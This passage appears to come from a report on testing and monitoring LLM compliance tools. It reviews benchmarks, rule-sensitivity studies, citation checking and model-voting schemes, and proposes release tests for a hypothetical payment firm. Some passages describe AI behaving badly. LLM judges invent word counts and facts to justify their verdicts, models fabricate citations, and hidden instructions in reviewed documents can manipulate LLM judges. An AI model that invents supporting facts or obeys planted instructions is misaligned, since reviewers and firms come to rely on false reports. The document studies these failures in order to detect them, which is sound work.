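Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.863 is its agreement with a median, which smooths out individual slips, while the experts' 0.651 is their agreement with one another. The two figures therefore do not show that the model is better than the experts. The same caution applies to *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Bhaladhare, 2026), a master's thesis in which an LLM assessed 90 security and governance controls on synthetic evidence. The LLM matched the consensus of two human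 assessors on 81.1% of controls, whereas the two assessors agreed with each other on 72.2%.

A fairer comparison is to leave one expert out and check whether the model or that expert agrees more closely with the remaining experts. Marino and colleagues ran this test on 60 excerpts with three annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an adequate substitute for all three, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 were for two. The other seven models could not replace any annotator.

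A median also hides which cases the experts disagreed on. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) advises financial firms that use panels of LLM graders to send cases with high disagreement to an expert instead of averaging the scores. Separating out disputed cases would also make sense for human labels. A test report could give the tool's miss rate on unanimous cases, where a miss is hard to excuse, and list the disputed cases separately with each expert's reasons.

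### The regenold challenge

The German company regenold tested newer systems in a 2026 challenge. The systems had to answer questions about the AI Act but not give verdicts on cases, so the challenge covers only part of what a compliance tool does. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes 110 questions, from single definitions to scenarios involving several companies. For each question, an expert wrote up to five criteria a correct answer must meet and listed the articles or annexes it should cite. An LLM, gpt-5.4, marked each criterion as a pass or a fail, and ordinary code checked the references.

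The test covered eight systems. Five were purpose-built assistants, four from companies and one from a university. The other three were off-the-shelf baselines: gpt-5.5 with web search, gpt-5.5 with retrieval from the text of the Act, and an unnamed search-based LLM from 2025. In easy mode, the system received only the question. In hard mode, the question came at the end of a scripted conversation. After the first answer, a simulated user objected that it might contain hallucinations and asked again, and only the final answer was scored.

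In both modes, two of the five purpose-built assistants, from Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI, beat all three baselines on the overall score. This score combines eight measures, including brevity and speed. On correctness alone, their lead shrinks or disappears. In easy mode, Ansvar AI met every criterion on 90.3% of questions, gpt-5.5 with retrieval on 89.4% and Pharos Labs on 89.1%. In hard mode, gpt-5.5 with retrieval came first with 89.1%. The weakest system scored about 62% in each mode. Specialisation did not help in AIReg-Bench either, where two models trained further on legal text had a lower kappa than all ten general models, though both were fairly small.

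The objection in hard mode was meant to make systems abandon correct answers, but it had little effect on the best systems. The search-based LLM's overall score rose by 5 points, apparently because its first answers were poor and it improved them on the second attempt.

Virgolin and colleagues also broke the failures down by how difficult the expert had judged each question to be.

| Question difficulty | Questions | Average number of criteria | Answers failing at least one criterion | Expected references missing |
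|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34 | 1.79 | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| Medium | 58 | 2.76 | 15.8% | 22.4% |
| Hard | 18 | 3.72 | 30.8% | 24.0% |

Answers to difficult questions failed almost twice as often, but they also had about twice as many criteria to meet. Once the researchers controlled for the number of criteria, the link between difficulty and failure was no longer statistically significant. A firm therefore cannot assume that a tool will make mistakes only on questions that people find hard.

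Missing references were about equally common at every level of difficulty. The figures exclude 12 questions that needed no reference. The systems often found the right article but not the right paragraph. For example, the search-based LLM found 83.0% of the expected articles and annexes in easy mode, but 53.6% when the paragraph also had to match. On a question about AI systems that interact directly with people, all 16 answers, one per system and mode, missed at least one expected reference. A reviewer may therefore see a justification that cites the right page of a policy but omits the clause that decides the case.

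These problems did not show in the writing style. The grader rated the tone of 99.2% of answers as professional and clear, including nearly all of those from the weakest system.

### Checking the automated grader

An LLM graded the answers, so the results depend on whether it graded them correctly. A human reviewer checked 50 of the grades and agreed with all of them. About half of the 50 came from grades that were failures or had changed when the LLM repeated the grading. In two cases, however, the LLM had passed the answer twice and failed it once, and the sample happened to include a pass. If it had included the failures instead, agreement would have been 96%. Fifteen of the 50 grades were for tone, which almost every answer passed.

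This check tests only whether the grader applied the criteria correctly. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can meet every criterion and still contain an invented claim that the grader does not detect. They add that gpt-5.4 may favour answers from models made by the same company, which would help the two gpt-5.5 baselines.

The criteria can also be questionable. Systems most often failed a question about whether an AI system counts as high-risk if it only organises or deduplicates information for one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The criterion required a clear "no", but systems tended to answer "not necessarily", and the grader marked 45 of 48 judgements as fails. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference. The cautious answer looks at least as accurate, because the exemption for such narrow tasks does not apply when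 a system profiles people, a point included in the challenge's own scripted conversation. One person wrote the criteria and a second reviewed them, so there was no panel whose disagreement could have exposed the problem.

### Tests in finance and data protection

*FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Alibaba employees, presents a benchmark for conversations between customers and financial chatbots. An LLM generated customers' questions from categories of violation in Chinese financial regulations, and several models wrote the answers. Three financial experts then labelled 1,050 question-answer pairs and initially agreed on 86.9%. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and discarded 30 pairs they could not agree on.

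The best general-purpose LLM reached an F1 of 78.7 out of 100 on the questions but only 64.1 on the answers, which are much longer. The team's own, far smaller model reached 90.2 and 85.4. Its training data came from the same process that generated the test, so its lead would probably be smaller at a firm whose documents look different. Discarding the disputed pairs also made the test easier for every model, and a working compliance department can't discard such cases.

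Money laundering poses a different problem because it is so rare. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) used two sets of synthetic bank transactions, in which 0.12% and 0.05% were illicit. Each set has over a million transactions, too many to put to several LLMs one by one. The researchers therefore kept every illicit transaction, added two legitimate ones for each, and weighted each legitimate one by the number it represented. Without the weights, a program that flags every transaction would have a precision of 33.3% on the reduced set, compared with 0.123% on the full set with the larger illicit share.

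Seven open-weight LLMs did barely better than flagging everything. But the prompts did not specify which transaction the model should judge, and 324 of the 3,753 prompts for the first data set did not contain that transaction. Nitarach and colleagues disclose this and have released a corrected version, but they have not yet tested an LLM on it. Until someone does, the poor results may be due more to the prompts than to the models.

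*Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) compared human and LLM answers about the privacy policies of real online shops under Saudi Arabia's data protection law. The researchers examined each difference to see whether the LLM was wrong, which an agreement score alone would not have shown. In 40 cases the LLM had been stricter, for example by not accepting indirect wording. They classed only two differences as LLM errors, both because the LLM had read contact details in the page's footer, outside the policy.

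### How many breaches a test needs

Suppose a tool misses a share p of breaches, and a test contains n breaches that are independent of one another. The chance that the tool catches all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would turn up at least one miss more than 95% of the time.

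To show that a tool misses fewer than 1% of breaches, a firm needs to test it on about 300 breaches without a miss. If the tool misses one, the firm needs about 475. AIReg-Bench steered 80 excerpts towards a breach, so even a perfect model could only have shown that its miss rate was below about 4%. The check of the regenold grader has the same limitation, because 50 agreements, even in a purely random sample, would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

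If the firm draws its test documents at random and 2% are breaches, it needs about 15,000 documents to get 300 breaches, which is six weeks of the payment firm's volume. At 20 minutes per document, one expert would need 5,000 hours to label them. At the 0.12% rate in the money laundering data, it would need about 250,000 transactions to get the same number of breaches.

Collecting known breaches from the files is much cheaper, but it leaves out breaches that nobody noticed, so the measured miss rate will probably be too low. This is one reason to sample live cases as well.

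A perfect result on 300 breaches also applies only to the mix of breaches in the test. If 10 of them concern government contracts, the firm can rule out only miss rates above about 26% for that kind. Near-copies of one case do not strengthen the result, because a tool that catches one will probably catch the rest.

Errors in the experts' labels also limit how low a miss rate the test can confirm. If 6 of the 300 documents labelled as breaches are actually compliant, a tool that makes no mistakes will clear them, and the test will record a miss rate of 2%. When experts disagree on one case in ten, labelling more documents will not let them confirm a miss rate below 1% unless they first settle the disputed cases.

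### Why generated cases may be easier than real ones

A firm with too few real breaches to test with could have an LLM write some. Marino and colleagues did this, and to keep the breaches realistic they asked for subtle violations, after short prompts had produced glaringly obvious ones. Their experts gave a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5, but a plausible document can still be easy to judge.

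One excerpt describes a system that warns of traffic hazards and was trained mostly on data from wealthy city centres. The excerpt openly states that outlying areas have about 35% of the roads but supply under 12% of the incident reports, and that the system underestimates the risk there. A company that wanted to pass an assessment might well leave these figures out. The generator had to include them because its instructions ruled out violations that consisted of lies or omissions in the documentation. This rule was reasonable, since experts cannot label a breach they cannot see, but it also excludes the kind of case in which the payment tool never receives the contract record.

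Real material is also messier than invented cases. In AIReg-Bench, the model never has to find the rule or notice that a second one applies. In the Saudi study, some shops' privacy policies looked empty in a browser although the page's code contained the text, and the researchers had to correct such cases by hand before the LLM could start. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) uses 1,951 real violations of EU data protection law in the source code of Android apps. No single method was best, as agents did well on whole files but plain LLMs were better at pinpointing individual lines.

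It is still unknown how much easier generated cases are than real ones for AI Act documentation, because the real documents needed for a comparison are confidential. A firm can make the comparison with its own files. It also has its own rules, and *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model that scores well on public compliance benchmarks may still fail a particular institution's policy controls. The payment firm could have an expert with access to the contract system label real past requests, then give the tool only what it would have received at the time.

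## Tests that change the rule or repeat the question

A tool can agree with experts without using the rule it receives, as GPT-4o's scores suggested when it was tested without the text of the AI Act. Testers can find out what a verdict depends on by keeping the case fixed, changing one other thing and running the tool again.

Some rule changes should alter the verdict. If the payment firm raises its threshold from €10,000 to €15,000, the €12,000 request with one signature becomes compliant. The verdict should stay the same when a tester rewords the policy without changing its meaning, or submits the same file twice. These tests need fewer expert labels than a benchmark, because two conflicting verdicts on one case reveal a fault even if nobody knows which is right.

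### Deleting, swapping and negating the rule

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured rule sensitivity, which is how often a verdict changes when the rule given to the tool is removed, replaced or reversed. They took 3,946 cases from 20 domains, including EU data protection, money laundering, US health privacy and the policies of platforms such as Reddit. In nearly every domain, half the cases were violations. Each prompt contained a rule and a scenario, and the model had to label the scenario "compliant" or "non-compliant".

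The researchers then changed the rule in three ways. They deleted it, swapped it for a rule from another domain, or negated it by turning "must" and "shall" into "must not" and "shall not". They skipped the negation test when a rule contained neither word.

For one case and one change, the score is 1 if the verdict differs from the original verdict and 0 if it stays the same. Suppose the payment tool receives the rule "Two managers must approve any payment above €10,000 to a sales agent" and finds the €12,000 request non-compliant.

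| Rule given to the tool | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Non-compliant | 0 |
| A rule about booking hotels | Compliant | 1 |
| "Two managers must not approve any payment above €10,000…" | Compliant | 1 |

The rule sensitivity for this case is (0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 67%. The first row is worrying because the tool reported a breach of a rule it did not have.

Given an unrelated rule, a perfect tool would change only about half of its verdicts. It would find nothing wrong and call every case compliant, so only the verdicts on violations would change. The five models changed far fewer than half.

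| Model | Changed after deletion | Changed after swap | Changed after negation | Changed overall | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.4% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.9% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
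| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

The four general-purpose models were right on 90% to 92% of cases, and two of them did slightly better without the rule.

Llama Guard is a safety filter trained to recognise 14 fixed categories of harmful content. When the researchers put the compliance rule where those categories normally go, it answered "compliant" to nearly everything. This is a reason not to repurpose such a filter, but it is weak evidence about tools built on general-purpose models.

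Sadhu and colleagues also found a direction in the internal activations of each of the four general-purpose models that separates compliant from non-compliant cases. Changing the rule moved a case along this direction by an average of only 13% to 23% of the usual reading. They caution that the models may represent the rule elsewhere.

### Whether the cases needed the rule

The low scores may have an innocent explanation. Some verdicts are easy to guess without the statute, as when a hospital sends patient records to a newspaper, and models have seen many public laws in training. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), models wrote programs that decide whether Korean companies count as small or medium-sized. Measured against a reference version of the rule, the programs scored 0.979 when the models received the relevant provisions, including the transitional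 ones, 0.951 with only the current law and 0.936 with no law.

To test this explanation, Sadhu and colleagues selected the cases that each model judged correctly with the rule and incorrectly without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, or at most 5% of the total. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of these models' verdicts on those cases, and all 49 of Llama Guard's. The researchers conclude that models are much more sensitive to the rule when the outcome depends on it.

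This control is weaker than it looks because it selects cases whose verdict changed when the right rule was removed. A swap also removes the right rule, so many of the same verdicts will change again. The researchers calculated how many changes to expect if the verdicts before and after the swap were unrelated, given how often each model answers "compliant". The expected rate was 67% to 72% for the general-purpose models and 100% for Llama Guard. Only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded its expected rate, with 78% against 67%. Negating the rule changed 33% to 52% of the general-purpose models' verdicts in this group, which was no more than chance would produce, although the samples were small. The control shows that the rule text affects some verdicts, but not that the models apply the text correctly in those cases.

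The study has other limits. The standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, so the deciding clause may often have been missing from the start. The researchers tested only open models that they ran themselves, all of them small or fairly old. Many answers can probably be inferred from the scenarios alone, since accuracy without any rule stayed near 90% in a test where guessing would give about 50%.

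Rule sensitivity was higher on other material. Llama-3.3-70B changed 31.8% of its verdicts on ContractNLI, where the model judges whether a contract excerpt supports or contradicts a statement. It judged 78.6% of the unaltered cases correctly. It changed 25.5% of its verdicts on a set of questions from LegalBench, but its accuracy was no better than chance, so some of those changes may have been guesses. Because rule sensitivity varies with the material, a firm has to measure it on its own documents.

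A model's prior knowledge also helps the payment firm less than it helps someone checking a famous statute. The firm lowered its threshold to €10,000 in January, and that change is not in any model's training data. A tool that relies on what such policies usually require will be right only where the firm's policy matches the usual one.

As a remedy, Sadhu and colleagues required models to quote the rule before answering. They tested this on the cases whose verdicts had not changed under any alteration. No model improved significantly, and Qwen2.5-7B became 2.8 percentage points less accurate, even though the new prompt also supplied the whole rule instead of only the first 300 characters.

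### What newer models do with a changed rule

Nobody appears to have published the same three-way test on the current frontier models. The closest substitute is *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), in which models read a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then judged the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. When a lenient policy replaced a strict one, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdict on 118 of 200 records, always from unsafe to safe. Four smaller models changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, and only one of those changes was from safe to unsafe. These models clearly respond to the policy, at least when the change is as broad as "any violation" becoming "clear and significant violations".

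*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found the opposite for a different kind of decision, whether to look for evidence of danger before going ahead. Removing a stated obligation changed none of GPT-5.5's decisions in 23 selected cases, whereas removing the cost of looking changed the decision in nearly all the selected cases for every model. With only 23 cases, the true rate at which removing an obligation changes GPT-5.5's decision could be as high as about 12%.

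A compliance tool also has to choose between versions of a rule. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on Chinese court judgments from 2022 to 2024. A new Civil Code had replaced several older statutes by then, but the old law still governed some disputes because the events predated the Code. The models had to identify the provisions that applied. All nine scored above 0.70 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law did.

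The models made these mistakes even though, when shown a single provision, they could tell whether it came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute at least 88% of the time. A hint about the timing of laws raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.237 to 0.416 at high reasoning effort, which is still poor. In the payment firm, the same mistake would be applying the new threshold to a payment from December, which would cause a false alarm.

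A model's verdict on a rule can also change when the prompt includes other rules. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six models check 500 chatbot conversations against 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published rules for its models, presented both one at a time and all together. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

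Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and the model was almost always more lenient when given all the rules. The verdict on the whole set conflicted with the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57 rules.

Some of that growth comes simply from running more checks. If a model wrongly reports a violation on 2% of checks and the errors are independent, 57 separate checks have a 68% chance of producing at least one false alarm. But the number of checks does not explain why the models judged the same rule more leniently when other rules surrounded it. Liao and colleagues had no expert labels, so the stricter verdicts may not always be correct. Still, a firm that wants fewer false clears has a reason to check one rule at a time and accept more false alarms. Requiring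 a verdict on each rule within a single answer was not a dependable substitute, because it made three of the models more consistent and two less so.

### Different words, same meaning

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether the wording of a question affects the answer. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a navigation device inside a car counts as a car "accessory", and used nine different wordings to ask whether the policy covered the loss. For example, they asked for "yes or no", for "no or yes", for agreement with a statement, or for a choice between A and B. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer across all nine wordings.

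That number makes the models look worse than they would be in ordinary use. Some wordings are hard for people too, such as "do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered". GPT-4, whose answers came closest to those of human participants, gave the same answer to all nine wordings on just 5 disputes, but on another 63 only one wording produced a different answer. Most of the other models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. Even so, when the researchers set aside the four most difficult wordings, the answers were unanimous in only a third of the cases. They warn that people who want a particular outcome could keep rephrasing the question until they get it. A compliance department can prevent this by standardizing the prompt and recording every change to it.

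Newer models cope better with rewording, though the smaller ones still have trouble. Weng and colleagues rewrote their safety policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators confirmed that each rewrite in a sample kept the same scope, exceptions and other legal features. They then compared how often verdicts changed after a rewrite with how often they changed when the model simply received the identical prompt again:

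excess change = share of verdicts changed by the rewrite − share changed by a plain rerun

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewrite and 6.8% on plain reruns. Subtracting the rerun rate left an excess of 1.1 points. Without this subtraction, it would have looked like the least stable model. GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess, although 6.3% of its verdicts differed between identical runs.

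For three smaller models, moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to a separate section at the front changed 6.4% to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rerun rate. Weng and colleagues say such cosmetic edits affect the models about as much as real changes in strictness. That seems overstated, because the real changes altered 32% to 71% of verdicts. But an effect of 9 points is still large for a compliance department that reorganises its policy manual and expects verdicts to stay the same.

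### Same verdict, different reasons

A tool can also return the same verdict every time but support it with different facts. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), a study from the software company Workday, examined this with two invented human resources applications, one that drafted performance reviews and one that wrote career statements. Four models produced 320 texts from synthetic employee profiles. The same four models then judged every text against yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review stayed within 200 words, and justified each answer. Each model assessed each text 90 times, for a total of 115,200 assessments, and was set to vary its output as little as possible during this judging.

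For both applications, repeated runs gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time on average, on factual questions as well as questions about tone.

Shergadwala measured the consistency of the justifications separately. For each question about each text, he grouped the justifications that gave the same evidence and calculated the largest group's share. This share averaged 19% for the 200-word limit and was 30% for the word limit on career statements. A judge might report 185 words in one run and 192 in another and pass the text both times. At least one of those numbers is wrong, and probably both are, because the model generates a plausible number instead of counting. When the judge had to find specific items in the text, such as two project examples, the share was above 90%.

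| What the judge had to check | Share of justifications in the largest group |
|---|---|
| Review has no more than 200 words | 19% |
| Career statement sounds action-oriented | 35% |
| Review contains the exact required keys | 72% |
| Review gives at least two project examples | 96% |
| Review uses a specific phrase for areas of growth | 99% |

The low figure for the action-oriented question is less alarming than the one for word counts, because a text has only one word count but may contain several energetic verbs. A judge that cites "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next may be right both times. The grouping was also strict, so different phrasings of one opinion could count as different reasons.

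In normal use, the payment firm would run each request once, so the reviewer would see one number, stated confidently, and would not know that a second run would give a different one. If the justification includes the claim that a manager approved the payment on 3 March, the reviewer has to open the file to check it. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for every check it can do, such as those on counts, formats and exact quotations.

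The study measured consistency, not accuracy, and its judges included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models that are now old. It also left out instructions of the form "if X, do Y". Many compliance rules have that form, including the requirement for a second signature above €10,000, so the 99% agreement may not hold for them.

### Release tests for the payment firm

Before the payment firm puts its tool into use, it could run the following tests on past requests whose correct verdicts nobody disputes.

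| Test | Expected result | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the policy text. | The tool reports that it has no rule to apply. | The tool gives any request a verdict of "compliant". |
| Raise the threshold to €15,000 and resubmit requests between €10,000 and €15,000 that have one signature. | Every verdict changes from "non-compliant" to "compliant". | Any verdict stays the same. |
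| Change the date of those requests from January to December, with both versions of the policy in the store. | The tool applies the older threshold and clears them. | The tool applies the wrong threshold to any request. |
| Supply the full policy manual instead of the single rule. | The verdicts stay the same. | The tool clears any breach that it flagged under the single rule. |
| Move the rule on government contracts to the front of the policy. | Verdicts change no more often than on plain reruns. | The tool clears any breach that it flagged in every plain rerun, or the excess change on compliant requests is above 5 points. |
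| Run each request 20 times. | The verdict, amount, threshold and quoted clause are the same each time. | The tool clears a breach in any run, or a justification contains an amount or quotation that is not in the file or the policy. |

The threshold test is probably the most useful of these. It avoids the main weakness of deleting or swapping a rule, because exactly one verdict is correct before the change and exactly one after it. Prior knowledge cannot help the tool pass either, especially if the firm also tries an unusual threshold such as €11,300.

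Weng and colleagues set the 5-point limit in advance as the threshold for a difference large enough to matter. It would be too high for breaches, because the firm has about 200 a month and 5 points could mean 10 more false clears each month.

Twenty runs are enough to reveal most unstable verdicts. If the tool clears a particular breach in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Ordinary code can compare the verdicts and search the file for each amount and quotation, so the repetition takes computing time but little staff time. Research cited by Shergadwala has found that hidden instructions in reviewed documents can manipulate LLM judges, so the firm's security team should test for these too.

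Passing the threshold test on 100 requests without a failure would rule out failure rates above about 3%. The test is strict, since a tool that fails on only 1% of such requests still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100. If the firm tried three different sets of requests without fixing anything, that tool would have about a 75% chance of passing at least one of them. After a failure, the firm should therefore find the cause before testing again on new requests, and it should record every attempt.

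A pass also applies only to the version that the firm tested. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how well models apply rules with nested exceptions, could not reproduce several of its results for frontier models six weeks later with the same prompts and test software. The most likely cause in one case was a fault in the earlier test setup, but the study could not rule out a change in the model. The firm should save the requests, prompts and settings along with the results, and rerun the whole test set whenever the model, the prompt or the policy store changes.

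## Detecting failures in live use

Once the payment firm's tool has passed its release tests and gone live, the firm can look for further errors in two ways. A program or a second model can check every output before anyone acts on it, and people can examine a sample of the requests the tool cleared.

### Looking up citations and quotations

A program can search the rule store for each citation and quotation in a justification. If the policy ends at clause 7.5, a search for clause 7.6 finds nothing, and the program sends the case to a reviewer. If a quotation differs from the policy by even one word, an exact text comparison finds no match.

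Searches for outside sources are less conclusive because no index is complete. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) covers 40,840 citations in text written by language models. The checks confirmed 21.7% as real, classed 42.9% as fabricated, and could not settle the remaining 35.4%. For example, academic indexes don't cover US court decisions, so failing to find a decision there is no evidence that it was invented. A compliance tool needs a similar "could not verify" category, or reviewers will soon learn to ignore its warnings about invented rules.

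A citation to a real case can also be wrong. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified five kinds of fault in real court filings: a case that does not exist, a name and reference that belong to different cases, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a case that does not support the claim. They planted such faults in excerpts from US appeal briefs and added case summaries written by LLMs. Of the 4,499 citations in this material, 1,107 were faulty.

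An agent built on GPT-5, with legal search tools, found 84.4% of the faults. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because page numbers were hard to get without a commercial database. Given its F1 of 55.0%, only about 41% of its flags were correct. That share would probably be lower in ordinary work, where far fewer than a quarter of citations are faulty.

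In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models notice incorrect legal citations when given the cited text. The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. Verma found that they tended to accept a wrong page because it dealt with the same topic. For the payment firm, the equivalent error is citing the right policy but the wrong clause.

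Prompting models to verify support on the cited page raised detection in court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but the models also rejected more valid citations. Even with the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of wrong pages in court opinions and rejected 34.9% of valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and rejected 4.1%. Some apparent misses may not be errors, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

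A lookup can also confirm a rule that no longer applies. If the old policy is still in the store, the search will find the €15,000 threshold word for word. The program should therefore search only the version of the policy in force on the date of the request.

A lookup also doesn't reveal what the justification leaves out. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes an agent that reviews scientific papers and has to link every criticism to an entry in its log. The cited entries supported 98.3% of its points, and 87.2% of those entries were faithful to the paper. In a separate test, its reviews identified only 27% of planted logical errors, though the best competing system identified only 21%. Similarly, the payment tool could quote the two-signature rule accurately but omit the stricter rule for government contracts.

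### Writing exact rules as code

Ordinary code suits rules that leave no room for judgement, such as those on amounts, signatures and dates. Given the same input, it returns the same result every time, and an auditor can read it. Its errors come mostly from its inputs. If a model reads €12,000 in a scanned letter as €1,200, even a correct comparison will give the wrong result, so the code should take the amount from the payment system where it can.

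Code does worse at judging whether something looks suspicious. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) compares ways of deciding which money laundering alerts to escalate. Fixed rules and thresholds found 78% of the suspicious alerts, but only 18% of the alerts they escalated were suspicious, for an F1 of 0.29. An LLM alone scored 0.41, and two conventional machine learning models scored 0.51 and 0.56. The study's own system, which had the LLM work from retrieved evidence, did best overall.

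The payment firm could use code to check the threshold and the signatures, and use the model to assess whether the recipient counts as a sales agent. If the model also checks the signatures and its result differs from the code's, the firm gets a warning, with little extra work, that something is wrong with the file or the model.

### Repeating a case and comparing models

Running a case several times exposes unstable verdicts. Suppose the tool clears 14 of the firm's 20 missed breaches in every run, and the other 6 come from a group of 12 breaches that it clears half the time. If the firm runs each case three times and flags it whenever any run does, it still misses the 14 and, on average, 1.5 of the 12, so the total falls from 20 to 15.5. A majority vote over three runs would leave the average at 20, because a breach with an even chance of being cleared in one run also has an even chance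 of being cleared in at least two out of three.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot catch an error it makes every time. A model can return the same verdict almost every time and still support it with invented facts, as happened with Shergadwala's judges. A different model might not make the same mistake, so a firm may prefer to compare several models' answers.

*How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2026) checks 95 real configuration files for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software, against 30 criteria drawn from GitHub's documentation, such as caching files to reduce build time. Four fairly small open models answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each criterion in each file, 2,850 items in all. When the models split, GPT-5 gave a fifth opinion.

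| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| All four models agreed | 758 |
| Three of the four agreed | 1,104 |
| The models split two against two, or two against one and one | 988 |
| Split items on which GPT-5 sided with the majority | 564 |
| Split items left for people | 424 |
| Items that people then reviewed | 79 |
| Items dropped without review | 345 |

Abrokwah and Ghaleb report that GPT-5 cut manual work by 81%, from 424 items to 79. The saving comes from the 345 items that nobody reviewed. Unlike a research project, a compliance department can't drop undecided items, because it still has to decide whether to pay.

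The word "majority" also overstates the agreement between models. When four models split two against two, whichever answer GPT-5 picks becomes the majority with three votes. In the other kind of split, the "majority" is two models out of four.

Comparisons with human answers conflict. The study reports that GPT-5 agreed with expert judgement on 87% of the 79 reviewed items, but it was right on only 48% of 295 hand-checked answers, about the same as the much smaller Phi-4 (49%). The paper does not reconcile the 87% and 48% figures. Gemma-3 had the highest agreement rate of the four open models, 90%, but was right on only 25% of the hand-checked answers. These answers came from the 424 unresolved items, so accuracy on the whole set was probably higher. The manual check did not cover the 564 items that GPT-5 settled or the 1,862 on which at least three models had agreed.

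Current models share many of their mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they erred independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* includes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Two models that each err on 8% of cases would both err on 0.64% if their errors were independent. At 7.7 times that rate, they both err on about 5%, so the second model repeats roughly six in ten of the first model's errors.

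A vote among the three was right on 93.3% of the pairs, barely above their average of 92%. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the vote was right on 68.0%, below the average of 71%. Frontier models shared few errors with weaker open models. Adding five open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the independent information from the equivalent of about 1.9 votes to 3.8. The vote of all eleven was still slightly less accurate than a vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

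Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used a multiple-choice test, and the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one. Weighting the votes may not help much either. Kohli found that established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between his panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected if the votes were independent.

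Using a different type of AI judge may not prevent shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised "decision model" that scores texts against set criteria. When models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so a firm has good reason to send the case to a person. But because models can make the same mistake, their agreement does not justify leaving a case out of the samples described below.

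### When a reviewing model may change a verdict

A second model can also replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested a safeguard called an evidence gate. In one set of tasks, a model chose among seven groups of public projects, looking for the one with the greatest total benefit among those that stayed within a budget and reached enough people in a protected group. A reviewer then examined the choice. Under "broad override", the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under the evidence gate, it took effect only if the reviewer recorded how the original choice broke a requirement and how the replacement met it, and a program confirmed the record against the data.

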